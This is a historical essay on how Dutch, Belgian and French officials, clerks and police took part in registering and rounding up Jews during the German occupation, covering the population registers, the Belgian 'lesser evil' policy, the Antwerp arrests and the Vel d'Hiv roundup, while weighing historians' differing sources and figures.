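Daily work also made cooperation feel normal. The historian Gert Jan van Setten studied how Dutch officials drafted legislation with their German supervisors, who numbered several dozen in each ministry. He found that the supervisors were mostly capable professionals who respected Dutch expertise and helped to keep NSB members out, according to NL Times' *Dutch officials cooperated closely with German occupiers during WWII* (2023). Together they produced rules on income tax, rents and health insurance, and 399 occupation measures were still in force in 1951. Van Setten did not investigate the persecution of the Jews, but he argues that this cooperation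 made a criminal regime look more or less reasonable.

### Registration and the identity card

The registration of all Jews began in January 1941, and Bakker found no record of any official protest against it. The Germans had issued the ordinance, but carrying it out relied on a Dutch system. Since 1939 every inhabitant had been recorded on a standardised card in the local population register. At German request, the State Inspectorate of Population Registers, under Jacob Lentz, had also registered everyone aged fifteen and over and issued them with identity cards. It kept the registration forms and copies of the identity cards in a villa in The Hague.

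After checking a Jew's form, the clerk stamped a J on the person's card in the register and attached a small tab to it. Amsterdam had 800,260 cards, and the tabs let a clerk pick out the Jewish ones in a single movement. The town hall then sent the forms to The Hague, where other officials sorted them by place and name and made lists and statistics for the Germans. In May 1941 Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map of where the city's Jews lived.

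Clerks thoroughly checked how many Jewish grandparents people had entered on their forms. Francina Meijer, who was sixteen, entered two on the form she submitted in March 1941. Five days later an official checked the register, crossed out "two" and reclassified her as a full Jew. Bakker stresses that much could depend on such a change, because the Germans did not persecute half-Jews in the same way as full Jews. The change mattered less in some of his other examples. Two boys aged three and five were already on record as members of a Jewish congregation, and the German rules generally put members with two Jewish grandparents among those to deport. The clerks may also have been right about the ancestry. Nothing suggests that they wanted to harm these children, and they checked the forms as they would have checked any others.

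Dutch officials were still checking people's Jewish ancestry in 1944, after the Germans had declared the country free of Jews. In March the inspectorate reprimanded Amsterdam because nineteen new forms lacked a date of dispatch. A clerk in The Hague later examined the case of a baby girl, born that April, who had one Jewish grandfather. He noted that the grandfather was certainly a quarter Jewish, and that Jewish descent for the other three quarters was very unlikely but "not yet proven".

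Historians often single out Lentz. He once wrote to Hans Calmeyer, the German official who ruled on doubtful ancestry, that German praise encouraged him and his staff to do their duty with full devotion. Their motto was "To keep the population's books is to serve". Bakker's text dates the letter to October 1942, after trains had taken tens of thousands of Jews away, but his footnote gives October 1941. Lentz could not have known of mass deportations from the Netherlands in October 1941, so the uncertain date makes the letter weaker evidence of indifference. He could have done little without clerks in some 1,050 municipalities. When Amsterdam went on strike in February 1941, only one employee of the department that included the population register joined.

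The registers supplied the addresses for the arrests, and the J identified people as Jewish at identity checks. Officials kept the forms up to date with notes such as "removed" or a date of death in the Mauthausen concentration camp, so the file gradually became a record of who was left. In February 1943 someone stamped and initialled the form of Hans, the German boy whose answers an official had corrected in 1941. The Germans had emptied his Amsterdam orphanage ten days earlier.

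The secretaries-general heard some objections but could treat them as a nuisance. In March 1941 they discussed a German rule that required people to report mentally disabled Jewish children. A child protection league had complained, and an attempt to keep the information out of Lentz's registers had failed. The secretaries-general decided that they had to cooperate. According to the minutes, if the league still received a subsidy, "we can exert some influence" on it.

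### The police

The college had much less control over the police, because Rauter directed the national police service. Between the autumn of 1941 and the autumn of 1942, some 350 to 400 policemen had to leave, some for an "anti-German attitude". In May 1942 Rauter created the Voluntary Auxiliary Police, about two thousand Dutch Nazis whom the Germans trained and then used mostly in their home towns. The regular force also became simpler on 1 December, when the village constabulary disappeared, leaving municipal police in the larger towns and the marechaussee, a national gendarmerie, in the countryside.

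By then ordinary officers had been fetching Jews from their homes for months. Only one of Amsterdam's 2,400 policemen openly refused, an inspector who received such an order in August 1942. Bakker contrasts these officers with the clerks, because a policeman on the doorstep saw the old people and children he was taking away and could not tell himself that he was only filling out a form. Some officers quietly warned families or reported that nobody was home. But most believed that a policeman should do his duty, and they disapproved of colleagues who shirked it.

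Four Catholic police inspectors in Rotterdam had conscientious objections to arresting a group of 25 Jews and, with their commander's knowledge, consulted their bishop. He replied that in principle they were not allowed to make the arrests and should try to get out of the assignment. If that failed, and only about 25 cases were involved, they could go ahead. His answer was much like the one they would have received from within the police.

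Bakker writes that Dutch policemen carried out most of the deportations. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that the regular police made about a quarter of the arrests, even if he counts the special units of Dutch Nazis as policemen.

*Verzet en jodenvervolging in Overijssel* (Flap, Croes and colleagues, 2001) compared municipalities in the eastern province of Overijssel, where 56 per cent of 4,188 Jews died. Fewer Jews survived where more auxiliary policemen lived per Jewish inhabitant, but more survived where there were more regular policemen per Jewish inhabitant. The town of Losser had 0.84 regular officers per Jewish inhabitant and Goor had 0.27. In the study's model, this difference was associated with a survival rate about 12 percentage points higher in Losser, other things being equal.

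Flap and colleagues suggest that a larger regular force was more likely to include someone who leaked or delayed orders. This would fit a theory by Lammers, a sociologist of occupation, about the "good collaborator" who uses his position to weaken the occupier's measures. The finding is tentative, however, because the study covers only about forty places, and the highest ratios come from villages with two or three Jewish inhabitants, where a single death changed the survival rate by a third or a half. The researchers also had no direct evidence of what the officers did. They summarise earlier work, including the police historian Guus Meershoek's, as showing that policemen sometimes disapproved of the deportations but most carried out their orders.

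### The mayors

By June 1941 the Germans had removed only 21 mayors, according to Ernst Althaus, who headed the German office for Dutch personnel. Nearly all the mayors whose town halls registered Jews that spring had therefore held office before the invasion or taken office in the usual way since. Later the Germans installed NSB members as mayors in many municipalities, especially large ones and those with many Jews.

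According to Flap and colleagues, the sociologist Peter Tammes compared 265 municipalities and found that having an NSB mayor had no significant effect on the share of Jews who survived. When he analysed individuals instead, he found that Jews under an NSB mayor had a lower chance of survival, and that how long they had lived under one also mattered. In Overijssel, the number of months under an NSB mayor had no measurable effect.

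One explanation is that non-Nazi mayors acted much like Nazi ones. Another is that by 1942 mayors had little influence, because the registers were complete and the Germans could give orders to the police directly. The figures are not enough to decide between these explanations, but Tammes's results for individuals suggest that the mayor made some difference.

More recent archival work supports the first explanation. Historians at Radboud University spent over four years examining municipal administrators for about fifty municipalities, mainly in connection with Jewish property. Project leader Wim van Meurs says in the university's *Volendam street name to be changed following investigation into wartime municipal government* that ninety per cent of wartime administrators did little or nothing to protect Jewish citizens. That figure sounds more like a rounded impression than a count. He adds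 that mayors who did not cooperate with a deportation request often lost their posts. But some municipalities also bought Jewish houses that the occupiers offered for sale, and van Meurs found no sign of real principled opposition there.

Romijn (2018), in *Dilemma’s van gezagsdragers in zware tijden*, treats the choice to stay in office as a dilemma with great consequences for other people. A few mayors used their position to help. J.J.G. Boot of Wisch, in the east of the country, let his officials secretly obstruct German measures and encouraged policemen to warn people before an arrest. Van Meurs considers Van Baar, the mayor of Edam-Volendam, more typical. Van Baar was not an NSB member, and he did little or nothing for the 22 Jewish residents whom the Germans deported from Edam.

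## Where did the Belgian policy of the lesser evil lead?

The Belgian policy of the lesser evil (*politique du moindre mal*) meant staying in office and making concessions to prevent something worse, the same reasoning that kept many Dutch mayors in office. In June 1940 the case for it was easy to see. More than 200,000 Belgian soldiers went to German camps as prisoners of war, and some two million people, including many officials, had fled their homes. Somebody had to find food, restore transport and deal with unemployment.

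### The case for staying

Memories of the German occupation of 1914–18 made the alternative to this policy look frightening. Schram mentions the massacres, looting and deportation of Belgians, after which the authorities wanted their own people in any post that might fall vacant. Early in 1918, Belgian judges collectively stopped work over a German measure they considered unacceptable. The Germans set up their own courts instead, and Van Goethem writes that this plunged the country into deep disorganisation. That precedent made it harder to argue for a joint refusal in 1940.

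Business leaders reasoned similarly. They followed the "Galopin doctrine", named after the governor of the Société générale, a powerful holding company. Factories would reopen and supply Germany, which would have less reason to carry off machines and workers as it had in the previous war. In return, Belgium would be able to import food.

The native fascists whom the secretaries-general wanted to keep out belonged to the Flemish nationalist VNV and Léon Degrelle's Rex movement. Both parties hoped to take power under German protection.

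The policy did badly by its own standards. The fullest study of it, *La Belgique docile* ("Docile Belgium"; Van Doorslaer, Debruyne and colleagues, 2007), is the report of an official inquiry requested by the Belgian Senate. It found that the policy did not bring the results officials had hoped for, either in food imports or in sparing Belgians from forced labour. VNV members took over the interior ministry and a new national labour office. This doesn't prove that resignation would have been better, since a Belgium run entirely by the VNV might have suffered more. But the officials kept making concessions long after it was clear how little they were getting in return.

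### The executioner and the condemned man

In the autumn of 1940 the German military administration asked the secretaries-general to issue anti-Jewish measures themselves. Schram describes three options they had: issue the measures and carry them out, refuse any involvement and leave the Germans to act alone, or let the Germans issue the ordinances and have Belgian offices apply them.

The secretaries-general refused to issue anti-Jewish orders, so the Germans published the ordinances of 28 October in their own name. Some senior officials still had doubts about applying them, and the secretaries-general asked the Council of Legislation for advice. The Council was a body of leading judges and lawyers under an advocate-general of the Court of Cassation. On 21 November its permanent committee recommended passive execution, which meant applying German anti-Jewish orders without taking the initiative.

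The committee supported this by defining participation in a measure as helping to draw it up or carry it out. In its comparison, an executioner participates because he carries out the sentence, but the condemned man only undergoes it, even if he lays his head on the block unprompted.

On paper, the municipality was only responding to requests from Jews. Jews had to ask to be entered in the register, and the clerk then stamped a note that the person "has requested his enrolment in the Register of Jews". Jewish café owners likewise had to ask the municipality for the notice that marked their business as Jewish.

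The comparison does not support the advice. If the condemned man stands for the Jew at the counter, it shows only that he was not to blame for his own persecution, which was not in dispute. The committee had to rule on the clerk, who was carrying out a measure against someone else on a third party's orders, as an executioner does. An executioner does not write the sentence or choose the victim, so he is as passive as the committee wanted Belgian officials to be, but he still participates by the committee's own definition.

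One could defend the argument by treating the Belgian state as the condemned man, a defeated country submitting to a stronger power. The comparison would fit a ministry that stood by while German police removed its Jewish staff, but not one that sent its own clerks to remove them.

Officials also told themselves that registering Jews was a kindness, because those who failed to register risked prison, fines and the loss of their property. Each individual did face that risk, but the Germans had to find people before they could punish them for not registering, and that would have been much harder before the registers existed.

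The committee did not mention article 46 of the Hague Regulations, which protects the lives, property and religion of people under occupation. Van Doorslaer and colleagues call its advice legally highly questionable and doubt that the omission had much to do with law. In their view, the country's leaders did not want to endanger their cooperation with the Germans for a group of whom only about 5 per cent had Belgian nationality.

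That is an inference, but reactions at the time support it. The Brussels judiciary and the Free University of Brussels both protested to the Germans about the removal of Jews from public posts, which affected about a hundred Belgian citizens. According to Schram, nobody objected to the registration, which affected tens of thousands of people, nearly all of them foreigners.

### From applying orders to helping

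Passive execution at least gave officials a limit to check their actions against. In October 1940, before the Council gave its advice, the secretary-general for education, Marcel Nyns, agreed to a German request for a commission to inspect schoolbooks, partly for their "Jewish content". A year later he issued a circular banning textbooks that Jews had written or published.

The "Jood-Juif" stamp of July 1941 more clearly crossed the line, because no German ordinance required it. Romsée, a member of the VNV, ordered it at the Germans' request. He also pressed the municipalities to report Jews who did not come to have their cards stamped. Anyone could consult the register of Jews without showing identity papers. Romsée was a political collaborator, so his conduct is poor evidence of routine compliance. The municipal clerks who followed his instruction are better evidence, because most had been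 doing the same job before he arrived.

The expulsions to Limburg involved far more officials. In December 1940 the German command in Antwerp began sending foreigners, in practice almost all Jews, from the Antwerp district to Limburg, a province in the east. The governors of both provinces and the municipalities carried out the measure, and Belgian offices issued 8,609 expulsion orders. Belgian authorities at every level then helped organise the journeys, the housing and the work. In the spring and summer of 1941 the same people had to move again, back to Antwerp or to Brussels, Liège or Charleroi.

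Some of the help Belgian police gave the Germans required no new orders. Throughout the occupation, they went on enforcing a strict Belgian law on foreigners from 1939. More than nine in ten Jews in Belgium were foreigners, so the ordinary supervision of foreigners also covered most Jews. Municipal police checked Jews' personal details and the signs on Jewish businesses, and passed reports of infringements to the Germans.

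Forced labour brought Belgian officials closer to the deportations. By the spring of 1942 the Germans had closed or seized most Jewish businesses, leaving many Jews without work. On 8 May the military administration set the terms of forced labour for Jews and put the national labour office, headed by Frits-Jan Hendriks of the VNV, in charge of organising it. The secretaries-general refused to cooperate, and the one responsible for labour resigned because he had lost all control over the office. The office, which was Belgian only in form, still organised nine transports between June and September, taking 2,252 Jewish men to northern France to build the coastal fortifications known as the Atlantic Wall.

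The traditional authorities did work that the labour office could not do alone. In Antwerp, the city police delivered the call-up papers and escorted the men to the station. In *Insa Meinen*, a critical review of a German historian's work, Saerens counts 1,526 men from greater Antwerp. That autumn the Germans deported at least 1,245 of them to Auschwitz through the camp at Mechelen.

Removing these men also made their families easier to catch. Saerens found that mothers left alone with children were less likely to move house or go into hiding, and that the Germans deported such families at a higher rate than the already high Antwerp average. He estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 families were in this position. The policemen who walked the men to the station in June could hardly have foreseen this, but by August they were collecting people from the same streets.

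Jewish leaders also acted on the reasoning of the lesser evil. When the Germans created the compulsory Association of Jews in Belgium in November 1941, its president, the chief rabbi Salomon Ullmann, asked senior figures in the churches and the state what he should do. He later testified that they had advised him to accept, to stay at his post and above all "not to adopt a heroic attitude". The following July, the Sipo-SD ordered the association to call up 10,000 people for "work" in the East. An official threatened its administrator, Maurice Benedictus, with harsher methods if the association refused. Benedictus agreed, hoping to soften the fate of those who had to go. The association drew up a list of 12,000 names, but only about a third of the people it summoned reported to Mechelen.

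### Brussels and Antwerp in 1942

From June 1942 every Jew over six had to wear a yellow star, and the Germans expected the town halls to hand out the stars. The nineteen mayors of the Brussels area refused. Their chairman, Jules Coelst, wrote to the German command on 5 June that they could not take part in a measure that so directly attacked the dignity of every human being, "whoever he may be".

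On 6 July Coelst refused to let the police look for Jews who had ignored their call-up for northern France, and on 3 September he refused to provide officers for a roundup. The Germans had to do without the Brussels police, and Saerens stresses that they never punished the city's leaders or threatened to send them to a camp.

Coelst was an unlikely defender of the Jews. Before the war he had made several anti-Jewish statements, and he had been active in a middle-class organisation sympathetic to authoritarian ideas. In his wartime memoir, after describing his decision about the star, he remarked that he did not love the Jews "as a community". He added that separate schools for their children had not troubled him much, although he had told the Germans in writing that such schools were undesirable.

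He also suggested that the Jewish association hand out the stars instead, and was annoyed when its representatives objected. "I thought to do them a favour," he wrote. Benedictus later testified that he had asked Coelst why Brussels had made the register but refused to hand out the stars. According to Benedictus, Coelst answered that in 1940 people had not yet been so sure of a British victory. This account is second-hand, but it fits the tone of the memoir.

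Officials in Antwerp and Charleroi distributed the star, and those in Antwerp also stamped it on identity cards. Schram thinks that Liège may have distributed it too, but Saerens writes that Liège followed Brussels in refusing, as do Van Doorslaer and colleagues.

Antwerp's police then took part in several roundups. On 15 August they helped the Germans seize about a thousand people, including children and the elderly. An operation planned for 27 August failed because some policemen had warned Jews in return for gifts. The next day the Germans told the police to arrest a thousand Jews themselves, and threatened the police commissioners with imprisonment in Breendonk, a brutal camp south of the city.

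During the night of 28–29 August, the Antwerp police arrested 1,243 Jews, all of them foreigners, and handed them to the Sipo-SD. Van Goethem puts the number at about 1,150. Both figures are well above what the Germans had demanded. The Germans ordered the arrests, but Belgian policemen carried them out on their own, which happened nowhere else in Belgium.

The threat of Breendonk was serious and largely explains what the police did that night. But nobody had threatened the policemen who escorted men to the station in June, or those who joined another roundup on 11–12 September, in which the Germans captured 1,422 people. The threat also does not explain why Mayor Leo Delwaide and the public prosecutor did not protest afterwards.

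Antwerp's leaders could also have used von Falkenhausen's letter of July 1941, which made a concession to policemen who had scruples about an arrest. Delwaide had received the letter and passed it to his chief commissioner, who distributed it to the force. A commissioner facing imprisonment in Breendonk might reasonably have doubted that a year-old letter from the army would protect him from the Sipo-SD. Delwaide did not raise the letter on his behalf, although he could have.

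Van Goethem cites figures showing that the Germans deported at least 65 per cent of the registered Jews of Antwerp, against 37 per cent in Brussels, 35 per cent in Liège and 38 per cent in Charleroi. Insa Meinen, the historian whom Saerens reviews, objects that the files behind these figures cover 85 per cent of the registered Jews in Antwerp but only 53 per cent in Brussels. If the missing Brussels files belonged mostly to people who were deported, the Brussels figure would be too low. Saerens replies that a sample is enough, and that the sociologist Robert Braun found a similar gap using an additional source.

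The gap is probably real, but the police account for only part of it. The Germans carried out several roundups in Antwerp and one in each of the other cities. Flemish SS men also hunted Jews in Antwerp, where Jews lived closer together. One Catholic priest in eight helped Jews in Antwerp, compared with one in two in Brussels. Officials in Charleroi handed out the star, but the deportation rate there was about the same as in Brussels, so distributing the star seems to have mattered less than police arrests.

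### Ideology or routine

Van Doorslaer and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to politics. Antwerp's leaders supported the "New Order", the authoritarian reorganisation of society that the occupiers and their allies promoted. Early in 1942 they had merged the city and its suburbs into a greater Antwerp along New Order lines, and they did not want to endanger the project by quarrelling with the Germans over foreign Jews. The Brussels mayors were patriotic and anti-German. They also knew that a greater Brussels was coming and that New Order sympathisers would soon replace them.

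The report applies a similar explanation to the whole country. In 1940 and 1941 much of the Belgian elite had lost faith in parliamentary democracy and wanted an authoritarian state under the king, though not necessarily a Nazi one. Hostility to foreigners, often mixed with antisemitism, was common in the same circles. The report accepts that the legal rules were unclear and that most officials had limited room to act, but it still concludes that ideological motives lay behind the decisions of November 1940 and the events in Antwerp.

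If they are right, routine compliance explains less of the Belgian case than the conduct of its clerks suggests. Delwaide and his aldermen could share part of the occupier's ideology without being Nazis, and they had something to gain from the occupation.

Other historians disagreed before the report was published. Most members of its advisory committee felt that the conclusion paid too little attention to circumstances, especially in comparing Brussels with Antwerp. The researchers promised to take this into account, but the final text still puts the emphasis firmly on ideology.

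Van Goethem, who sat on the committee, had already pointed to circumstances as an explanation. He argues that officials in Antwerp behaved much like those in Brussels, Liège and Charleroi for most of the first two years, and that the Antwerp roundups resembled those in Paris and Amsterdam. In each place, an administration that had survived a change of power was anxious to preserve its institutions.

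His most striking evidence is that, after the liberation, Antwerp policemen who had taken part in the roundups reported colleagues to the military prosecutor for insulting or hitting Jews. They evidently did not realise that their own conduct was also a problem. A committed antisemite would have had little reason to complain. The reports are what one would expect from men who thought an arrest was proper police work as long as they did it politely. The prosecutors later dropped the cases against the Antwerp police.

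The Brussels refusal was also partly a matter of routine. Majerus (2003), in *Logiques administratives et persécution anti-juive*, uses it to argue that historians have framed the persecution too narrowly. Saerens, drawing on Majerus's research, writes that the Brussels public prosecutor ordered the police in 1941 to refuse all German orders to make arrests. Coelst gave a similar instruction, and both applied to Jews and non-Jews alike. Brussels constables who stayed out of the September roundup were therefore obeying their superiors, as were the Antwerp constables who took part in roundups.

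In August 1941 Charles Collard, the prosecutor-general in Brussels, declined to pass on von Falkenhausen's letter because it affirmed a general duty to make arrests for the Germans. He wrote to a colleague that the Germans had so far given way whenever Belgian authorities refused such orders. But his silence left prosecutors in Antwerp, which was also in his jurisdiction, without the clear instruction that the Brussels police had received.

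Prejudice does not clearly distinguish the two cities. In *The Year of Silence*, a Brussels Times interview about a later book, Van Goethem says that as far as he knows Delwaide was not known for antisemitism. Saerens, however, writes that both Delwaide and Coelst were known for anti-Jewish and xenophobic attitudes before the war. If Saerens is right, two Catholic politicians with similar prejudices made opposite decisions. Their aims under the occupation and what they stood to lose by a quarrel seem to explain those decisions better than their views of Jews do.

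The political explanation is therefore strongest for the city leaders, who decided whether to use the objections available to them and, in Antwerp, had political reasons not to. It is weaker for the constables, most of whom followed their leaders' orders. Career concerns may also have played a part in Brussels, where mayors who were about to lose their posts had less to protect.

Meinen objects to the report for a different reason. She regrets that Belgian historians have put Belgian cooperation at the centre of the story, and calls the report detailed but full of errors. By her count, Belgian authorities arrested about 4,300 of the 24,906 Jews deported from the country, including the men sent to the Atlantic Wall. More than half of the deportees fell into German hands singly or in small groups. Saerens, who wrote the opening chapter of *La Belgique docile*, accepts the figures but thinks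 she plays down the Belgian share. He points out that counts of the wives and children whom others later arrested do not include the policemen who had escorted the fathers to the station.

### Property and Belgian workers

The first deportation train left Mechelen on 4 August 1942, and Belgian crews drove at least one of the later trains across Belgium. The central authorities did not protest openly. A German report that September noted that the deportations had caused little stir, since nine out of ten Jews were foreigners. The Belgian authorities settled for a German promise to spare Jews with Belgian citizenship, which lasted about a year. This promise is the best evidence that the lesser-evil policy protected anyone, but the Germans made it because they feared Belgian protests. It therefore shows the value of being able to object at least as much as the value of cooperating.

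The notaries behaved differently. The Germans wanted to sell the houses of "absent" Jews, and a sale of land or buildings required a notary. In July 1942 the military administration reprimanded the president of the Brussels chamber of notaries for the profession's reluctance. It said it could not accept that sales which caused no difficulty in France and the Netherlands should be impossible in Belgium.

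In September the Antwerp chamber of notaries concluded that the owners kept their rights. It sent this opinion to the public prosecutor, referred to the civil mobilisation booklet and asked for instructions. On 24 October the prosecutor replied that notaries could not take part in the sales. He cited article 46 of the Hague Regulations and the constitution's protection of property.

The notaries held to this position despite German pressure. The Germans eventually had to appoint a German notary authorized to act in Belgium, and by then few people wanted to buy.

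Both legal texts had been in force in November 1940, when the Council of Legislation did not mention article 46. The notaries used the procedure that the booklet prescribed, and it worked. Van Doorslaer and colleagues observe that the legal elite had disregarded the constitution over a register of Jews but refused to compromise over private property. They add that two years and several Allied victories separated the two decisions. The notaries may also have been protecting themselves, since a post-war court could annul such a sale and the deed would carry the notary's name. Even so, they showed that legalism did not always favour the occupier. The Antwerp prosecutor who answered them so clearly in October had raised no objection when the city's police arrested more than a thousand people in August.

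The central administration changed course in October because the Germans introduced compulsory labour in Germany for Belgians on the 6th, not because of the treatment of Jews. The Belgian authorities now held that their police could not make arrests for the Germans without a basis in Belgian law, an argument they could already have made in July. The military administration had announced on 30 September, after the large roundups, that Belgian police would in principle no longer have to help with such operations.

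Jews who had survived until then benefited from the change. Thousands were in hiding, and Belgian police played no significant part in arresting Jews in 1943 and 1944. Many officers thought it wise to investigate often but find little. Van Doorslaer and colleagues suspect that senior officials were also preparing for the questions they would face after a German defeat. The government in London had never told them that their earlier conduct needed correcting.

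In September 1943 the Germans broke their promise and arrested the Jews with Belgian citizenship. Nine of them died during a transport to Mechelen. The secretaries-general protested officially and, for the first time, clearly invoked article 46, but they stayed in office and did not tell their subordinates to do anything differently.

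## Why did French police carry out the Vel d'Hiv roundup?

On 16 and 17 July 1942, the Paris police arrested nearly 13,000 Jews on the orders of their own government, in the largest roundup in western Europe during the war. They held the families with children in the Vélodrome d'Hiver, or Vel d'Hiv, an indoor sports arena that gave the operation its name. The Antwerp police made a much smaller mass arrest six weeks later, but they did so under a threat from the Sipo-SD.

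### The bargain

In the spring of 1942, planners in Berlin still expected to deport only about 6,000 Jews from France that year. In June Himmler ordered them to clear Europe of Jews within a year. Karl Oberg, an SS general and Himmler's new representative in Paris, then demanded 40,000 Jews from the French government. The historian Laurent Joly gives this account in *Un point sur la persécution des Juifs et la Shoah en France* (2019), published in the journal of the Fondation pour la Mémoire de la Déportation. Pierre Laval, who had headed Pétain's government since April, left his police chief, René Bousquet, to find a solution.

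Bousquet wanted an agreement that would let his police work independently in the occupied zone. In 1941 French policemen had carried out mass arrests in Paris alongside German soldiers and police, and Vichy found it humiliating to see its men under German supervision. Joly told Mémoire d’Auschwitz (2021), a Belgian remembrance association, that Bousquet was obsessed with the "honour" and "sovereignty" of the French administration in the occupied zone.

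The two sides met on 2 July. Klarsfeld's *French Children of the Holocaust* quotes the German minutes, which Oberg's aide wrote. Oberg said he was still studying Bousquet's proposals for a police agreement. Bousquet then said that Pétain and Laval did not want French police to make the arrests in the occupied zone. The French had "nothing against the arrests themselves", he said, but it would be "embarrassing" for French police to carry them out in Paris. In the unoccupied zone, Vichy was willing to arrest and hand over only foreign Jews.

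Helmut Knochen, who ran the Sipo-SD in France under Oberg, could not accept this. He had a few hundred German policemen for a job that needed thousands, and he did not want them on the streets of Paris, where they would have stirred up anti-German feeling. He replied that Hitler would "certainly not show understanding" if the French government obstructed the arrests. Bousquet gave way and said he was ready to arrest foreign Jews throughout France, in the numbers the Germans wanted. The Germans agreed to leave French Jews alone "for the moment".

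Klarsfeld treats Bousquet's agreement as a surrender to a threat. Joly calls it a monstrous deal, in which Bousquet promised the 40,000 on condition that the French could choose the victims and do the work themselves. Both descriptions fit the minutes. Bousquet dropped the demand that Germans make the arrests in Paris, but in return his police could operate without the Germans. He had little to bargain with once he had said he did not object to the arrests. Knochen's threat concerned Vichy's relations with Hitler. In the minutes as Klarsfeld quotes them, Knochen did not threaten to punish Bousquet or the police.

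The Germans had only postponed the arrest of French Jews. The day before the meeting, Eichmann and Theodor Dannecker, the head of the Gestapo's Jewish section in Paris, had signed a plan to deport every Jew in France. On 6 July Dannecker reported to Berlin that naturalised Jews would follow in a second phase.

Senior officials of the Paris police prefecture then settled the details with Dannecker. The police would arrest men from 16 to 60 and women from 16 to 55, with some exemptions. The original dates were 13–15 July, but the Germans let the French postpone the operation until after Bastille Day to avoid unrest, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Vélodrome d'Hiver (Vél d'Hiv) Roundup*.

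### The children

Dannecker's plan of 15 June left children under 16 behind but allowed for deporting them later. According to Dannecker, Laval proposed on 4 July that children from the unoccupied zone should go with their parents, and said of Jewish children in the occupied zone that "the question does not interest him". Dannecker reported both statements to Eichmann two days later and asked whether he could deport children under 16.

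In the unoccupied zone, the idea of arresting the children came from Laval. In Paris, according to Joly, the Germans took it for granted that the police would seize the children with their parents and that the SS would murder them a few weeks later. Laval could have objected, since most of these children were French citizens, but he left the decision to the Germans. 70 Voices' *The Question of Jewish Children Does Not Interest Him*, a page on a Holocaust education site, therefore overstates his role in Paris when it traces the idea to him.

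On 10 July Laval told his cabinet that he had acted "with humane intentions" so that children could stay with their parents. Klarsfeld doubts this. Laval also had a political reason to avoid separating families. *La rafle du Vélodrome d’Hiver* (2012), a short history by Adam Rayski, a leader of the Jewish resistance in Paris, quotes the historians Michael Marrus and Robert Paxton, who found that prefects often reported public distress at the separations.

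Some police officials went further than Laval. On 17 July, with about 4,000 children in custody, Louis Darquier de Pellepoix, Vichy's commissioner for Jewish questions and a fanatical antisemite, thought that children's homes in and around Paris could take them. But the police representatives had repeatedly asked for the deportation trains to include children, according to a report by Heinz Röthke of the Gestapo's Jewish section. Klarsfeld names the leading figures as Jean Leguay, Bousquet's delegate in Paris, and François and Tulard, the prefecture's two main officials on Jewish matters. They argued that looking after the children for long would cause considerable difficulties.

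Röthke wanted the children on his trains, so he had a reason to emphasise French support when he reported to Berlin. But if his report is accurate, these officials saw the children largely as an administrative burden and wanted to send them away for that reason. Klarsfeld thinks antisemitic ideology had hardly influenced the officials.

### From the card index to the front door

The prefecture's department for foreigners had organised the census of Jews in 1940 and compiled an index of more than 150,000 people. In August 1941, almost half of the 5,800 Jews police were looking for in one Paris district escaped, and a furious Dannecker ordered a new census. The prefecture typed up the results and kept them current, and this index became the main tool for the roundups of 1942.

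In July, prefecture employees pulled the cards of German, Austrian, Polish, Czechoslovak, Russian and stateless Jews. Working in a hurry, nearly a hundred policemen copied out 27,391 arrest cards, 25,334 for Paris and 2,057 for the suburbs, and sent them to 45 police commissioners. According to extracts from Joly's book in *Errements administratifs*, a teaching sheet from the French history teachers' association (APHG), about 2,500 of the cards were for men already arrested, many of them in camps since May 1941.

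The number of cards therefore differs from the number of people the police were after. Joly estimates in another extract from APHG that the cards also listed about 10,000 children. Adding the children and subtracting the men already in custody gives roughly 35,000, the figure Joly uses in CNRS News' *The Vel d'Hiv Roundup* (2022).

Émile Hennequin, the director of the municipal police, insisted that the roundup not disrupt normal duties such as directing traffic. He formed about 1,600 arrest teams, usually pairing a uniformed constable with a plainclothes officer. Another thousand men guarded the assembly points, and others escorted the buses. Joly puts the total at about 4,500, as do Yad Vashem and the Mémorial de la Shoah's *Commemoration of the Vel D'Hiv roundup of 16 and 17 July 1942*. If each team had two men, the staffing figures in Rayski's extracts from Hennequin's circular add up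 to only about 3,500, but the extracts are incomplete. The best figure is about 4,500, out of some 20,000 in the prefecture's police. It probably excludes the gendarmes who guarded the Vel d'Hiv under their own command.

Joly found that no Germans took part in the arrests, and even Dannecker was away from Paris. BBC News' *Holocaust in France* reports that a German soldier accompanied each pair of policemen, but the circular mentions only the two Frenchmen.

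In his circular of 13 July, Hennequin told the commissioners that their teams should work as fast as possible, without unnecessary words or comments. The men were not to discuss whether an arrest was justified. The commissioner was responsible for the arrests and would examine doubtful cases. This built role obedience into the procedure, because constables had orders not to judge the arrests and knew that a superior would answer for them.

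The teams also had an instruction sheet, dated 12 July. They were to ignore people's health. Before leaving a flat, they had to check that the gas, electricity and water were off, and hand the keys and any pets to the concierge. The sheet listed what people should bring, including two blankets, a pair of shoes and two pairs of socks. According to Joly, the instructions were also meant to keep conversation to a minimum, so that nobody could offer a bribe.

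The policemen reported to their stations at 4 a.m. on 16 July and began knocking on doors within the hour. Buildings did not display tenants' names, so the teams had to ask the concierges where to find each family. The concierges had collected the quarterly rent the day before, so they knew who was at home. Some falsely told the police that a family had left, while others urged them to search more thoroughly.

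Police took the people they arrested to a first assembly point in each district. APHG's *Rafle des 16 et 17 juillet 1942* lists town halls, schools, a garage and a gymnasium among these. The Paris transport company supplied fifty buses. Adults without children under 16 went to Drancy, and families went to the Vel d'Hiv. A clerk wrote the destination on the back of each card.

The prefecture counted 4,004 arrests by 9 a.m., 8,673 by 11.40 and 11,363 by the evening. Many people fled overnight, and police arrested only 1,521 more on the second day.

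The official total for the two days was 12,884 people: 3,031 men, 5,802 women and 4,051 children. The older figure of 13,152 is also a real count, but it runs to 20 July, according to *Rafle du Vel’ d’Hiv’*, a page by the French anti-racist group RAAR that draws on Joly. It covers 8,160 people in the Vel d'Hiv and 4,992 at Drancy. Stations had kept the cards of people who were out, and special teams kept visiting their addresses. Joly puts further arrests by the end of August at 1,200.

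He also calls it a myth that the operation had the code name "Vent printanier" ("spring wind"). Rayski and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum both repeat the claim.

The police had prepared almost nothing for the families in the arena. A social worker reported sick children, overflowing chamber pots and only two doctors. Between 19 and 22 July the police moved most of the families to camps at Pithiviers and Beaune-la-Rolande, south of Paris. According to a clandestine 1942 pamphlet that Rayski reprints, French gendarmes there used truncheons to separate mothers from their children. The Germans deported most of the parents first and the children a few weeks later. Only about a hundred of the people arrested in the roundup survived.

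### How much choice did the officers have?

The police found 8,833 people over 16, or 32 per cent of the number of cards. Excluding the cards for 2,500 men already in custody, the rate is about 35 per cent. Most of the adults on the lists therefore escaped, even though the police plans covered details as small as the water meters.

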